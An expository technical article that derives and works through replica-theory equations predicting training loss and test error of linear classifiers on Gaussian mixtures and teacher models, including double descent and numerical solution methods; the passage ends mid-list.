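# Predicting the learning curves of linear classifiers with replica theory, on random and learned features and on real images

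## Linear classifiers, feature maps and learning curves

A linear classifier sorts inputs into classes by computing a weighted sum of each input's features, which are numbers measured on the input. With two classes, the sign of the sum determines the class. With more than two, the classifier computes a separate sum for each class and picks the class with the largest. Linear classifiers are among the oldest machine learning methods, and they also form the last layer of most neural network classifiers. Over the past forty years, physicists and statisticians have found ways to predict how often a linear classifier will err after training on a given number of examples. When the inputs have many features, the calculation needs little beyond the means and covariances of the data (the average of each feature, and how strongly each pair of features varies together). It is only partly known how far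 this holds for real data, particularly images.

A linear classifier can take its weighted sum over features instead of raw pixels. A feature map is a function $\varphi$ that turns a raw input $a$ of $D$ numbers into $d$ new numbers, the features $x=\varphi(a)$. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has $D=784$ pixels. The map can leave the pixels unchanged, or it can produce random features. In *Learning Gaussian Mixtures with Generalised Linear Models*, Loureiro, Sicuro and colleagues (2021) computed random features by multiplying each image by a matrix of random Gaussian numbers and applying the error function, an S-shaped curve, to every entry of the result. Learned features are the activations of a layer of a trained neural network, held fixed while a linear classifier is trained on them. In *Learning curves of generic features maps for realistic datasets*,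 Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues (2021) used learned features from networks frozen at several stages of training.

### Fitting the weights

For two classes, with labels $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, the classifier computes a score

$$s=\frac{w\cdot x}{\sqrt d}+b,$$

where $w$ holds the $d$ weights and $b$ is an offset. Dividing by $\sqrt d$ keeps the score at an ordinary size however many features there are. Training on $n$ examples means finding the weights and offset that minimise

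$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(y_i,s_i)+\lambda\, r(w).$$

Here $\ell$ is a loss, which measures how badly a score fits its label, and $r$ is a penalty on large weights, with strength $\lambda$. Both are convex, so every local minimum is a global minimum. The table gives the usual two-class losses and their values for an example with true label $+1$.

| Loss | Formula | At score 0.3 | At score 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
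| Square | $\tfrac12(y-s)^2$ | 0.245 | 2 |
| Logistic | $\ln(1+e^{-ys})$ | 0.554 | 0.049 |
| Hinge | $\max(0,\,1-ys)$ | 0.7 | 0 |

The square loss is odd for classification because a score of 3 gives a larger loss than a score of 0.3, even when both are on the correct side. It is still used because its mathematics is simple. For $K$ classes, the common choice is the cross-entropy loss, $-\ln\left(e^{s_k}/\sum_j e^{s_j}\right)$, where $k$ is the true class and each class $j$ has its own score $s_j$. With two classes, it reduces to the logistic loss applied to the difference between the two scores.

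The ridge penalty is $r(w)=\tfrac12\sum_i w_i^2$ and shrinks all the weights. The $\ell_1$ penalty, $r(w)=\sum_i|w_i|$, also sets many of them to exactly zero.

This literature often uses three measures that are easy to confuse. Training loss is the average of $\ell$ over the training examples, without the penalty. Training error is the fraction of training examples that the classifier misclassifies. Generalisation error, or test error, is the probability that it misclassifies a new input. A training example with label $+1$ and score 0.3 is classified correctly, so it adds nothing to the training error, but it adds 0.554 to the total logistic loss.

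### Many examples and many features

A learning curve plots performance on new data against the number of training examples, $n$. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, define it as an average over all training sets of each size and distinguish it from the training curve, which tracks a single fit as the optimiser runs. Theorists usually plot the training loss on the same axis. A feature curve fixes $n$ and varies the number of features, $d$.

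Classical statistics covers the case where the number of features $d$ stays fixed while the number of examples $n$ grows. The fitted weights of a logistic model then scatter around the true ones, and a standard formula gives their spread. Common advice treats five or ten examples per feature as enough for this to apply. Sur and Candès (2018), in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, tested the advice on simulated data with $n=4000$ and $d=800$ and found that it failed. The fitted weights were about 1.5 times too large, which pushed the model's probabilities towards 0 and 1. In a run with different true weights, a fitted weight whose true value was zero had a standard deviation of about 4.75, while the classical formula gives 2.66.

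Ten times more data would not fix this if the number of features also grew tenfold, because the problem depends on the sample ratio $\alpha=n/d$, which is 5 in that simulation. The proportional limit keeps this ratio fixed while $n$ and $d$ both go to infinity. Each weight stays uncertain in this limit, because the number of examples per weight never grows. But fluctuations average out in quantities that sum over all the weights or all the examples, so the training loss and test error converge to definite values. A learning curve then becomes a deterministic function of $\alpha$ that one can hope to calculate. The approximation is already good at moderate sizes, and Sur and Candès found their limiting formulas very accurate for data sets like the one above.

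### Separability and double descent

If some weight vector puts every training example on its correct side, the data are linearly separable, and a logistic fit without a penalty has no solution. Multiplying those weights by any number greater than one pushes every score further in the right direction and lowers the loss, so the loss approaches zero as the weights grow but never reaches it.

Thomas Cover showed that if the labels are coin flips, large data sets are almost surely separable below a threshold of $\alpha=2$ and almost surely not separable above it. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, proved that a sharp threshold also exists when the labels depend on Gaussian features through a logistic model, and computed its location. Stronger dependence makes the classes easier to separate and raises the threshold. Unequal classes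 also move it. When nine-tenths of the examples are positive and the labels are unrelated to the features, the formula gives a threshold near 3.9. In simulations of this case with 4,000 examples, every data set was separable for $\alpha$ below about 3.6, and none was separable above about 4.2. Ridge regularisation penalises large weights, so a solution exists on both sides of the threshold. *The Impact of Regularization on High-dimensional Logistic Regression* (2019) counts this among the major advantages of regularisation.

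The square loss has a different threshold, because a perfect fit requires each score to equal its label. This gives $n$ equations in $d$ unknowns, which have a solution for generic features up to $\alpha=1$, whatever the labels are.

Suppose a classifier has 1,000 features and is trained on $n$ noisy labels with the square loss and almost no penalty. At $n=100$, many weight vectors fit all the labels, and the tiny penalty selects the smallest of them. As $n$ grows, the test error first falls, then climbs to a sharp peak at $n=1000$, where only one weight vector fits all the labels and its weights are enormous. Past the peak, no weight vector can fit all the noise, the noise averages out, and the error falls again.

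This shape is double descent. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues named it in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018) and showed it in a feature curve, where the number of features varies and the training set stays fixed. They fitted a classifier to 10,000 MNIST images using increasing numbers of random features. At 10,000 features, the classifier had very poor accuracy. With more features, the weights shrank and the accuracy rose above the best value reached with fewer than 10,000. Their explanation is that a larger set of features offers more ways to fit the data exactly, some of them with smaller weights and a smoother fit.

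The peak depends on the loss and on the penalty. Loog, Viering and colleagues (2020), in *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent*, point to older results in which support vector machines, which use the hinge loss, show no peak. For the cross-entropy loss with a very weak ridge penalty, Loureiro, Sicuro and colleagues found a cusp in the test error exactly at the separability threshold. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that double descent does not mean that bigger models always generalise better.

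### Two models of the data

Calculating a learning curve requires a model of how the examples are generated. Two such models are common, and both are built from Gaussian distributions.

In the Gaussian mixture model, each class $k$ is a cloud with its own mean $\mu_k$ and covariance $\Sigma_k$, and it supplies a share $\rho_k$ of the data:

$$P(x,\text{class }k)=\rho_k\,\mathcal N(x\mid\mu_k,\Sigma_k).$$

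The label is simply the identity of the cloud that the point came from.

The single-Gaussian model draws all the data from one Gaussian distribution, then labels them with a teacher, a rule such as $y=\operatorname{sign}(\theta\cdot u/\sqrt p)$, where $\theta$ is a fixed vector and $u$ holds $p$ features of the same input. In Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues' version, $u$ and $x$ may come from different feature maps, provided that they are jointly Gaussian. The classifier, which this literature calls the student, then has to approximate a rule based on features it may not be given.

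The choice matters for images that people have sorted into classes. Photographs of shoes and photographs of shirts form separate groups even without labels. Two distant clouds reproduce this separation, with few points in the gap. When a sign teacher cuts a single cloud through the middle, however, the density along the teacher's direction is highest at the boundary. The separation between two groups appears in the covariance of the pooled data only as a large spread in one direction, and one broad bump can have the same mean and variance as two narrow ones.

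Early tests fit this reasoning. Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues found that the single-Gaussian model mispredicted logistic regression on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs that they converted to greyscale and sorted into animals and everything else. Loureiro, Sicuro and colleagues modelled MNIST, sorted into odd and even digits, as a mixture of two Gaussians, one for each class, and got good agreement. The two results are not directly comparable because the data sets differ. The mixture is also an idealisation, since the even class contains five digits with quite different shapes.

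### The proximal operator and the Moreau envelope

The equations for the learning curves contain the loss only through a small minimisation problem. Take a number $\omega$, a label $y$ and a positive number $V$, and look for the $z$ that makes the loss small without straying far from $\omega$:

$$\operatorname{prox}_{V\ell}(\omega)=\arg\min_z\left\{\ell(y,z)+\frac{(z-\omega)^2}{2V}\right\}.$$

The map from $\omega$ to this best $z$ is the proximal operator. *Proximal Algorithms*, by Parikh and Boyd, gives its standard form, used here with $V$ as the parameter. The minimum value, as a function of $\omega$, is the Moreau envelope, a smoothed copy of the loss that has no corner even where the loss has one.

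For the square loss, setting the derivative to zero gives both in closed form:

$$\operatorname{prox}_{V\ell}(\omega)=\frac{\omega+Vy}{1+V},\qquad \text{envelope}=\frac{(y-\omega)^2}{2(1+V)}.$$

With $y=1$, $\omega=0.2$ and $V=1$, the operator moves 0.2 to 0.6, halfway to the label, and the envelope is 0.16. For the hinge loss and the label $+1$, the operator leaves $\omega$ unchanged if it is above 1 and otherwise raises it by $V$, up to a maximum of 1. For the logistic loss, we compute $z$ numerically.

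In the formulas of both 2021 papers, $\omega$ represents the classifier's score for an input it has not trained on, and $z$ is its score for a training example. $V$ measures how far training on an example can move its score towards its label. With the square loss, training on the example divides the distance between its score and its label by $1+V$, so in ridge regression the training loss is the test loss divided by $(1+V)^2$.

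### Matching errors and Gaussian scores

Real features are never exactly Gaussian, so applying either model to images relies on the claim that the difference does not matter. Yaakoubi, Louart and colleagues (2026) separate several claims that earlier work tended to treat as one, in *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization*.

Gaussian equivalence is the claim that training and test errors stay the same when Gaussian features with the same means and covariances replace the real ones. Yaakoubi and colleagues call this performance universality. In conditional Gaussian equivalence, the same replacement is made within each class, or given a few chosen directions of the data. Score universality is the claim that scores on fresh inputs follow a Gaussian distribution. This is plausible because a score is the sum of many small terms, but it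 fails when the weights line up with a direction in which the data are not Gaussian, such as the line between two class centres.

Gaussian stand-ins can give the right test error even when the scores are not Gaussian. Yaakoubi and colleagues simulated 50 examples with 30 two-humped features and noisy labels from a linear teacher, and fitted them with a blend of squared and absolute error. With squared error alone, the stand-ins gave the right test error although the scores were visibly not Gaussian. When the blend included absolute error, they gave the wrong test error. The average of $(s-y)^2$ depends only on the averages of $s^2$, $sy$ and $y^2$, so the rest of the distribution doesn't affect it. The fraction of scores with the wrong sign, however, depends on the whole distribution. On images of clothing, Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues likewise found that their Gaussian model predicted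 the squared error of ridge regression very well but got the classification error of the same fits wrong.

### Origins in statistical physics

The methods come from the physics of disordered materials. Gabrié, Ganguli and colleagues (2023), in *Neural networks*, trace this work to John Hopfield's 1982 model of associative memory, which led physicists to ask how many patterns a network can store. In 1988 Elizabeth Gardner and Bernard Derrida answered this question for a single artificial neuron, the perceptron, by computing the volume of weight vectors that classify a set of random patterns correctly. This volume shrinks to zero at two patterns per weight, which matches Cover's threshold.

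Physicists soon replaced random labels with labels from a teacher, and the first learning curves with abrupt jumps followed around 1990. A theoretical account of the peak at $\alpha=1$ appeared around the same time, nearly three decades before double descent had a name, as Loog and colleagues note. The physicists' work had "almost no impact" on machine learning, according to *Mean-field methods and algorithmic perspectives for high-dimensional machine learning* (2021). The data were one handicap, because many of the results, according to *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), assumed independent, identically distributed inputs with no relation to their labels.

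Interest returned when neural networks with far more parameters than examples were found to fit every label and still predict well, which classical theory could not explain. *Rethinking generalization requires revisiting old ideas* (2017) argued for returning to statistical mechanics, and work on double descent and high-dimensional logistic regression appeared within about a year. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, list the point where a model first fits all its data as the counterpart of a phase transition. By 2021 the two groups around Loureiro had dropped the old restriction on the inputs, one for a single Gaussian and the other for a mixture. Their formulas accept covariances measured on real images.

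## The equations that predict training loss and error

For a mixture of two Gaussian clouds, Loureiro, Sicuro and colleagues describe the trained classifier with thirteen numbers, six for each class plus the offset $b$, however many features it has. These numbers solve a closed set of equations whose inputs are the mean, covariance and share of each class, the loss, the penalty and the sample ratio $\alpha$. Given the solution, the training loss and the error rates are averages over a single Gaussian variable.

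### Two classes

Call the classes $k=+$ and $k=-$, with labels $y_k=\pm1$. Once training has ended the weights no longer change, so the score of a fresh example is a weighted sum of Gaussian features and is itself Gaussian. In class $k$ it has mean $m_k+b$ and variance $Q_k$, where

$$m_k=\frac{w\cdot\mu_k}{\sqrt d},\qquad Q_k=\frac{w^\top\Sigma_k w}{d}.$$

$m_k$ measures how well the weights line up with the class mean, and $Q_k$ measures how widely the scores scatter around it. The third of the order parameters, $V_k$, is the proximal operator's sensitivity parameter $V$, which now has a separate value for each class.

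Let $\xi$ be a standard Gaussian variable. Three quantities carry the effect of the loss:

$$\omega_k=m_k+b+\sqrt{Q_k}\,\xi,\qquad h_k=\operatorname{prox}_{V_k\ell}(\omega_k),\qquad f_k=\frac{h_k-\omega_k}{V_k}.$$

As before, $\omega_k$ is a fresh score and $h_k$ is a training score. The rescaled difference $f_k$ equals minus the slope of the loss at $h_k$, so it is the pull of the loss on the score. For an example that already fits its label well, $f_k$ is near zero.

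Each order parameter has a conjugate, marked with a hat. The conjugates come from the loss:

$$\hat m_k=\alpha\rho_k\,\mathbb E[f_k],\qquad \hat Q_k=\alpha\rho_k\,\mathbb E[f_k^2],\qquad \hat V_k=-\frac{\alpha\rho_k}{\sqrt{Q_k}}\,\mathbb E[f_k\,\xi].$$

The factor $\alpha\rho_k$ is the number of class-$k$ examples per feature. $\hat m_k$ is the combined pull of these examples on the class's score. Each example also pulls the weights in its own random direction, and $\hat Q_k$ is the strength of the resulting noise. $\hat V_k$ measures how quickly the pull weakens as the score moves towards the label.

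The loss also fixes the offset. No penalty acts on $b$, so at the minimum the pulls of the two classes must cancel:

$$\rho_+\mathbb E[f_+]+\rho_-\mathbb E[f_-]=0.$$

Loureiro, Sicuro and colleagues print this condition with each $f_k$ multiplied by $V_k$. Both versions give the same offset when $V_+=V_-$, but in general the offset that minimises the loss comes from the version without this factor.

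The remaining equations come from the penalty. They involve the solution $g$ of a random minimisation problem in which the training examples no longer appear:

$$g=\arg\min_w\Big\{\tfrac12\sum_k\hat V_k\,w^\top\Sigma_kw-\sqrt d\sum_k\hat m_k\,\mu_k\cdot w-\sum_k\sqrt{\hat Q_k}\;\eta_k\cdot\Sigma_k^{1/2}w+\lambda\,r(w)\Big\}.$$

Each $\eta_k$ is a vector of $d$ independent standard Gaussian numbers. The second term draws the weights towards the class means, the third adds noise with the shape of the class covariances, and the first and last hold the weights back. The vector $g$ has the same statistics as the trained weights, so it returns the order parameters:

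$$m_k=\frac{\mathbb E[g\cdot\mu_k]}{\sqrt d},\qquad Q_k=\frac{\mathbb E[g^\top\Sigma_kg]}{d},\qquad V_k=\frac{\mathbb E[g\cdot\Sigma_k^{1/2}\eta_k]}{d\,\sqrt{\hat Q_k}}.$$

The two groups of equations are coupled because the conjugates depend on $m$, $Q$ and $V$, which depend on the conjugates. Replacing the logistic loss with the hinge loss changes only the first group and the condition on $b$, while replacing the ridge penalty with the $\ell_1$ penalty changes only the second group. The replica method derives both groups by setting the derivatives of a single function to zero.

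### The ridge and $\ell_1$ penalties

With the ridge penalty, $g$ solves a linear system and the averages over $\eta_k$ have a closed form. Write

$$S=\Big(\lambda I+\sum_\kappa\hat V_\kappa\Sigma_\kappa\Big)^{-1}.$$

Then

$$m_k=\sum_{\kappa}\hat m_\kappa\,\mu_k^\top S\mu_\kappa,\qquad V_k=\frac1d\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_kS),$$

$$Q_k=\sum_{\kappa,\kappa'}\hat m_\kappa\hat m_{\kappa'}\,\mu_\kappa^\top S\Sigma_kS\mu_{\kappa'}+\frac1d\sum_\kappa\hat Q_\kappa\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_kS\Sigma_\kappa S).$$

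The first part of $Q_k$ is scatter along the weight direction set by the class means, and the second comes from the noise in the weights.

A further simplification applies when the class covariances share their eigenvectors $v_i$, so that the classes differ only in how much they vary along each of these directions. Let $\sigma_i^k$ be the variance of class $k$ along $v_i$, and let $\mu_i^k=\sqrt d\,\mu_k\cdot v_i$ be the rescaled component of its mean. With $R_i=(\lambda+\sum_\kappa\sigma_i^\kappa\hat V_\kappa)^{-1}$, the matrices reduce to sums over directions:

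$$m_k=\frac1d\sum_i\mu_i^kR_i\sum_\kappa\mu_i^\kappa\hat m_\kappa,\qquad V_k=\frac1d\sum_i\sigma_i^kR_i,$$

$$Q_k=\frac1d\sum_i\sigma_i^k\,R_i\Big(\sum_{\kappa,\kappa'}\mu_i^\kappa\mu_i^{\kappa'}\hat m_\kappa\hat m_{\kappa'}+\sum_\kappa\sigma_i^\kappa\hat Q_\kappa\Big)R_i.$$

In this form, the equations depend on the data only through the variances and mean components. Covariances measured on two classes of images usually don't share eigenvectors, and in that case the version with $S$ is needed.

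The $\ell_1$ penalty allows a similar reduction when the two clouds have opposite means and the same diagonal covariance. Each weight then solves its own one-dimensional problem. The solution is exactly zero when the combined signal and noise on that feature is smaller than $\lambda$ in size, and otherwise the penalty shrinks it. If a fraction $p$ of the weights is non-zero and $\hat V=\hat V_++\hat V_-$, the equation for $V$ becomes $V=p/\hat V$. With the square loss, $\hat V=\alpha/(1+V)$, so

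$$V=\frac{p}{\alpha-p}.$$

The effective number of features is therefore the number of non-zero weights. Training scores are easiest to change when that number is close to the number of examples.

### From order parameters to errors

Loureiro, Sicuro and colleagues obtain all three performance measures from the same few numbers:

$$\text{training loss}=\sum_k\rho_k\,\mathbb E[\ell(y_k,h_k)],\qquad \text{training error}=\sum_k\rho_k\,P(y_kh_k<0),$$

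$$\text{test error}=\sum_k\rho_k\,P(y_k\omega_k<0)=\sum_k\rho_k\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{y_k(m_k+b)}{\sqrt{Q_k}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below its argument.

The training formulas use $h_k$, the score after the proximal operator, and the test formula uses $\omega_k$, the score before it. To see why, suppose a classifier has trained on all the examples except one, and its score on that one is $\omega$. The weights are independent of the missing example, so $\omega$ has the same Gaussian distribution as the score of any fresh input. Once the example is added to the training set, changing its score from $\omega$ to $z$ requires moving the weights away from the minimizer of the rest of the objective, which raises the rest by about $(z-\omega)^2/(2V)$. The score after training is the $z$ that minimizes the sum of this increase and the example's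 own loss, which is $\operatorname{prox}_{V\ell}(\omega)$ by definition.

For the square, logistic and hinge losses, the move can turn a wrong sign into a right one but never the reverse, so the predicted training error never exceeds the test error. The training scores need not be Gaussian. With the hinge loss, every example whose $y\omega$ lies between $1-V$ and 1 ends up with $yh = 1$, so a finite fraction of the training set lies exactly on the margin.

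### A worked example

Suppose the two classes are equally common, round Gaussian clouds with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$, where $|\mu|^2=1$, and variance $\Delta=\tfrac12$ in every direction. With 1,000 features, a typical point lies about 22 units from the centre of its cloud, while the two centres are only 2 units apart. The classes are still fairly easy to separate if $\mu$ is known. Projected onto $\mu$, the clouds have means $+1$ and $-1$ and standard deviation 0.71, so cutting at zero misclassifies $\Phi(-\sqrt2)$, or about 7.9%, of the points, which is the lowest error any classifier can achieve.

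A trained classifier has to learn the direction from the examples. Suppose it uses the square loss $\tfrac12(y-s)^2$, a vanishing ridge penalty and two examples per feature ($\alpha=2$). By symmetry, $b=0$, $m_+=-m_-=m$, and the two classes share the same $Q$ and $V$. Adomaityte, Sicuro and Vivo (2023), in *Classification of Heavy-tailed Features in High Dimensions*, give the square-loss equations for round clouds whose variance may differ from point to point. Fixing the variance at $\Delta$ reduces their equations to the ones needed here.

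The pull is $f=(y-\omega)/(1+V)$. For the positive class, this gives $\mathbb E[f]=(1-m)/(1+V)$ and $\mathbb E[f^2]=((1-m)^2+Q)/(1+V)^2$. The stiffness summed over both classes is $\hat V=\alpha/(1+V)$.

The equation for $V$ involves nothing else. With $\lambda\to0$ it reads

$$V=\frac{\Delta}{\hat V\Delta}=\frac{1+V}{\alpha},\qquad\text{so}\qquad V=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}=1.$$

Next comes $m$. The two classes together supply a pull of $\alpha(1-m)/(1+V)$ along $\mu$, against a resistance of $\alpha\Delta/(1+V)$. The factors of $\alpha$ and $V$ cancel:

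$$m=\frac{1-m}{\Delta}=2(1-m),\qquad\text{so}\qquad m=\tfrac23.$$

The variance of the scores has one part from the signal and one from the noise:

$$Q=\Delta m^2+\frac{(1-m)^2+Q}{\alpha}=\frac29+\frac1{18}+\frac Q2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad Q=\tfrac59.$$

The score of a fresh positive example therefore has mean 0.67 and standard deviation 0.75, so the test error is $\Phi(-0.894)$, about 18.6%. The average of $(y-\omega)^2$ on fresh data is $\tfrac19+\tfrac59=\tfrac23$. On the training data, this average is smaller by a factor of $(1+V)^2=4$, and the loss includes a factor of $\tfrac12$, so the training loss is $\tfrac1{12}$.

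The training error shows how much the classifier has adapted to its training examples. With $V=1$ the proximal operator moves each score halfway to its label, so a positive example stays on the wrong side only if its score would have been below $-1$ without training on it. This happens with probability $\Phi(-\sqrt5)$, about 1.3%, whereas the same classifier makes mistakes about fifteen times as often on new inputs.

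### The strength of the ridge penalty

For any $\lambda$, the equation for $V$ in this example is a quadratic, and its positive root is

$$V=\frac{\Delta(1-\alpha)-\lambda+\sqrt{(\Delta(1-\alpha)-\lambda)^2+4\Delta\lambda}}{2\lambda}.$$

The equations for $m$ and $Q$ are then linear. At $\alpha=2$ they give the following values.

| $\lambda$ | $V$ | $m$ | $Q$ | Training loss | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
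| near 0 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.556 | 0.083 | 18.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.742 | 0.630 | 0.389 | 0.087 | 15.6% |
| 1 | 0.281 | 0.467 | 0.151 | 0.133 | 11.5% |
| very large | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 10.3% |

The fit to the training set gets steadily worse while the predictions get better. A strong penalty shrinks $m$ towards zero, but it shrinks $\sqrt Q$ by a larger factor, and the sign of the score depends only on their ratio. In the limit of large $\lambda$ the weights become a tiny multiple of $\sum_iy_ix_i$, which points along the difference between the two class averages. The ratio is then

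$$\frac{m}{\sqrt Q}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\Delta(1+\Delta/\alpha)}},$$

which is 1.265 here.

This is also the best result any method can reach if its only information about the direction of $\mu$ comes from the same training set. The gap between 10.3% and 7.9% comes from having to estimate the centres from two examples per feature. *The role of regularization in classification of high-dimensional noisy Gaussian mixture* (2020) had already reported that a strong ridge penalty can reach this optimum for two equal clouds.

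The result depends on how the examples are divided between the clouds. For the square loss, the offset is $b=\sum_k\rho_k(y_k-m_k)$. If 90% of the examples are positive and $\lambda$ is very large, $b$ approaches 0.8 while the rest of the score approaches zero, so the classifier labels every input positive. The result also changes when the clouds have unequal variances. For two balanced clouds with variances $\tfrac1{10}$ and $\tfrac1{100}$, Loureiro, Sicuro and colleagues found that the best $\lambda$ is finite and changes with $\alpha$.

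### Why the error peaks

With almost no penalty, $V=1/(\alpha-1)$ grows without limit as $\alpha$ falls to 1. The score variance behaves the same way:

$$Q=\frac{\alpha\Delta m^2+(1-m)^2}{\alpha-1}.$$

Meanwhile $m$ stays at $\tfrac23$ for every $\alpha$ above 1. The classifier keeps the same alignment with the true direction, but noise in all the other directions swamps it. The ratio that decides the test error is

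$$\frac{m}{\sqrt Q}=2\sqrt{\frac{\alpha-1}{2\alpha+1}},$$

which falls to zero at $\alpha=1$, where the classifier does no better than a coin flip.

Below $\alpha=1$ the classifier can fit every label. $V$ is then close to $\Delta(1-\alpha)/\lambda$, which is infinite in the limit of no penalty. Moving one score costs almost nothing, because many weight vectors fit the remaining labels equally well, and so every training score lands on its label. Solving the equations on this side gives $m=\alpha/(\alpha+\Delta)$ and

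$$\frac{m}{\sqrt Q}=2\sqrt{\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{2\alpha+1}}.$$

| $\alpha$ | $V$ | $m$ | $Q$ | Training loss | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | infinite | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 24.0% |
| 0.9 | infinite | 0.64 | 3.21 | 0 | 36.0% |
| 1.1 | 10 | 0.67 | 3.56 | 0.015 | 36.2% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.083 | 18.6% |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.133 | 11.4% |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.150 | 9.5% |

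The test error follows a double descent curve. It falls from 50% with no data to a first minimum of 23.2% near $\alpha=0.37$, climbs back to 50% at $\alpha=1$, then falls towards 7.9%. The peak is not visible in the training loss, which rises smoothly from zero as $(\alpha-1)/(6\alpha)$ for $\alpha>1$.

A ridge penalty keeps $V$ finite. At $\alpha=1$ the quadratic gives $V\approx\sqrt{\Delta/\lambda}$ for small $\lambda$, or about 70 when $\lambda=10^{-4}$. With $\lambda=1$ it gives $V=0.37$, and the test error at $\alpha=1$ drops from 50% to 13.3%.

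$V$ is easy to follow for the square loss because the loss has constant curvature. The gradient of the logistic loss shrinks as the score grows, so the equation for $V$ also involves $m$, $Q$ and $b$, and the peak moves to the separability threshold.

### More than two classes

With $K$ classes, the weights form a matrix $W$ with $K$ rows, and each input has a vector of $K$ scores. The label of class $k$ becomes the vector $e_k$, which has a 1 in position $k$ and zeros elsewhere. The mean score $m_k=W\mu_k/\sqrt d$ is now a vector, and $Q_k=W\Sigma_kW^\top/d$ and $V_k$ are $K\times K$ matrices. The off-diagonal entries of $Q_k$ measure how the scores for different classes vary together.

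The proximal operator acts on all $K$ scores at once:

$$\omega_k=m_k+b+Q_k^{1/2}\xi,\qquad h_k=\arg\min_z\Big\{\ell(e_k,z)+\tfrac12(z-\omega_k)^\top V_k^{-1}(z-\omega_k)\Big\},$$

with $f_k=V_k^{-1}(h_k-\omega_k)$ and $\xi$ a vector of $K$ standard Gaussian numbers. The loss then gives

$$\hat m_k=\alpha\rho_k\mathbb E[f_k],\qquad\hat Q_k=\alpha\rho_k\mathbb E[f_kf_k^\top],\qquad\hat V_k=-\alpha\rho_k\mathbb E[f_k\xi^\top]\,Q_k^{-1/2},$$

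and the condition $\sum_k\rho_k\mathbb E[f_k]=0$ fixes the vector of offsets. On the penalty side, $G$ is the matrix that minimises

$$\tfrac12\sum_k\operatorname{tr}(\hat V_kW\Sigma_kW^\top)-\sqrt d\sum_k\hat m_k^\top W\mu_k-\sum_k\operatorname{tr}\big(\Sigma_k^{1/2}\Xi_k^\top\hat Q_k^{1/2}W\big)+\lambda r(W),$$

where each $\Xi_k$ is a $K\times d$ matrix of independent standard Gaussian numbers. It returns

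$$m_k=\frac{\mathbb E[G\mu_k]}{\sqrt d},\qquad Q_k=\frac{\mathbb E[G\Sigma_kG^\top]}{d},\qquad V_k=\frac{\mathbb E[G\Sigma_k^{1/2}\Xi_k^\top]\,\hat Q_k^{-1/2}}{d}.$$

Loureiro, Sicuro and colleagues print the two inverse square roots to the left of the averages, but in general the inverse roots belong on the right. The order makes no difference when the matrices commute, as single numbers do.

The ridge formulas with shared eigenvectors still apply, with two changes: $R_i$ becomes the $K\times K$ matrix $(\lambda I_K+\sum_\kappa\sigma_i^\kappa\hat V_\kappa)^{-1}$, and the product $\hat m_\kappa\hat m_{\kappa'}$ becomes $\hat m_\kappa\hat m_{\kappa'}^\top$. The training loss is $\sum_k\rho_k\mathbb E[\ell(e_k,h_k)]$. The training error is the probability that the largest entry of $h_k$ is not the $k$th, averaged over the classes. The test error is the same probability with $\omega_k$ in place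 of $h_k$.

Ten classes require 2,410 numbers: two vectors of length 10 and four symmetric $10\times10$ matrices for each class, plus ten offsets. The count grows quickly with $K$ but does not depend on the number of features.

### Solving the equations numerically

Except in cases like the worked example, a computer has to find the solution by iteration. Loureiro, Sicuro and colleagues start from a guess for $m$, $Q$ and $V$, compute the conjugates from the loss equations, use these in the penalty equations to get new values of $m$, $Q$ and $V$, and repeat. They stop when a round changes the parameters by less than $10^{-5}$. Because the training problem is convex, the procedure should in principle reach the same solution from any starting guess.

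In the worked example, each round replaces $V$ by $(1+V)/\alpha$. At $\alpha=2$, $V$ goes from 0 to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, halving its distance to 1 each round. At $\alpha=1.1$, each round removes only about a tenth of the remaining distance, so the iteration slows down near the peak. The stopping rule is also less reliable there, since $V$ is still about $10^{-4}$ from its limit when it changes by $10^{-5}$ in a round.

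In other cases the iterates can overshoot and oscillate. The usual remedy is damping, which moves a parameter only part of the way to its new value in each round, for instance by averaging the old and new values. Damping cannot change the solution, because the old and new values are equal there and the update leaves them unchanged.

The loss equations take most of the computing time. For the logistic loss, every value of $\omega$ requires the solution of

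$$h=\omega+\frac{Vy}{1+e^{yh}},$$

and for the cross-entropy loss the unknown is a vector. Loureiro, Sicuro and colleagues draw between 10,000 and 100,000 values of $\xi$, solve for the proximal operator at each one and average the results. The random error of such an average is roughly 0.3% to 1% of the spread of the quantity, far above the stopping threshold, so the draws have to stay the same from round to round for the iteration to settle. With two classes, ordinary numerical integration over the single variable $\xi$ avoids the problem.

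The cross-entropy loss raises two further difficulties. The formula for $\hat V_k$ divides by the square root of $Q_k$, but with a ridge penalty the $K$ weight vectors add up to zero, so $Q_k$ has no inverse. An equivalent formula uses the matrix $H$ of second derivatives of the loss at $h_k$ and needs no inverse of $Q_k$:

$$\hat V_k=\alpha\rho_k\,\mathbb E\big[(I+HV_k)^{-1}H\big].$$

Loureiro, Sicuro and colleagues found this version more stable. The second difficulty appears when the penalty is very weak, because the minimisation inside the proximal operator develops a kink. They handled this by solving for a larger $\lambda$ first and then lowering $\lambda$ in steps.

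### One Gaussian cloud with a teacher

The single-Gaussian model gives a similar but smaller system of equations, because it has only one cloud. The label is $y=f_0(\nu)$, where $\nu=\theta\cdot u/\sqrt p$ is the teacher's projection of its own features $u$, and $f_0$ is a function such as the sign. Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues centre all features at zero and leave out the offset. Three numbers describe the fitted classifier on fresh data: the variance $Q$ of its score, the covariance $m$ between its score and $\nu$, and the sensitivity $V$.

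The data enter through the following quantities:

- the variance $\tau$ of the teacher's projection $\nu$,
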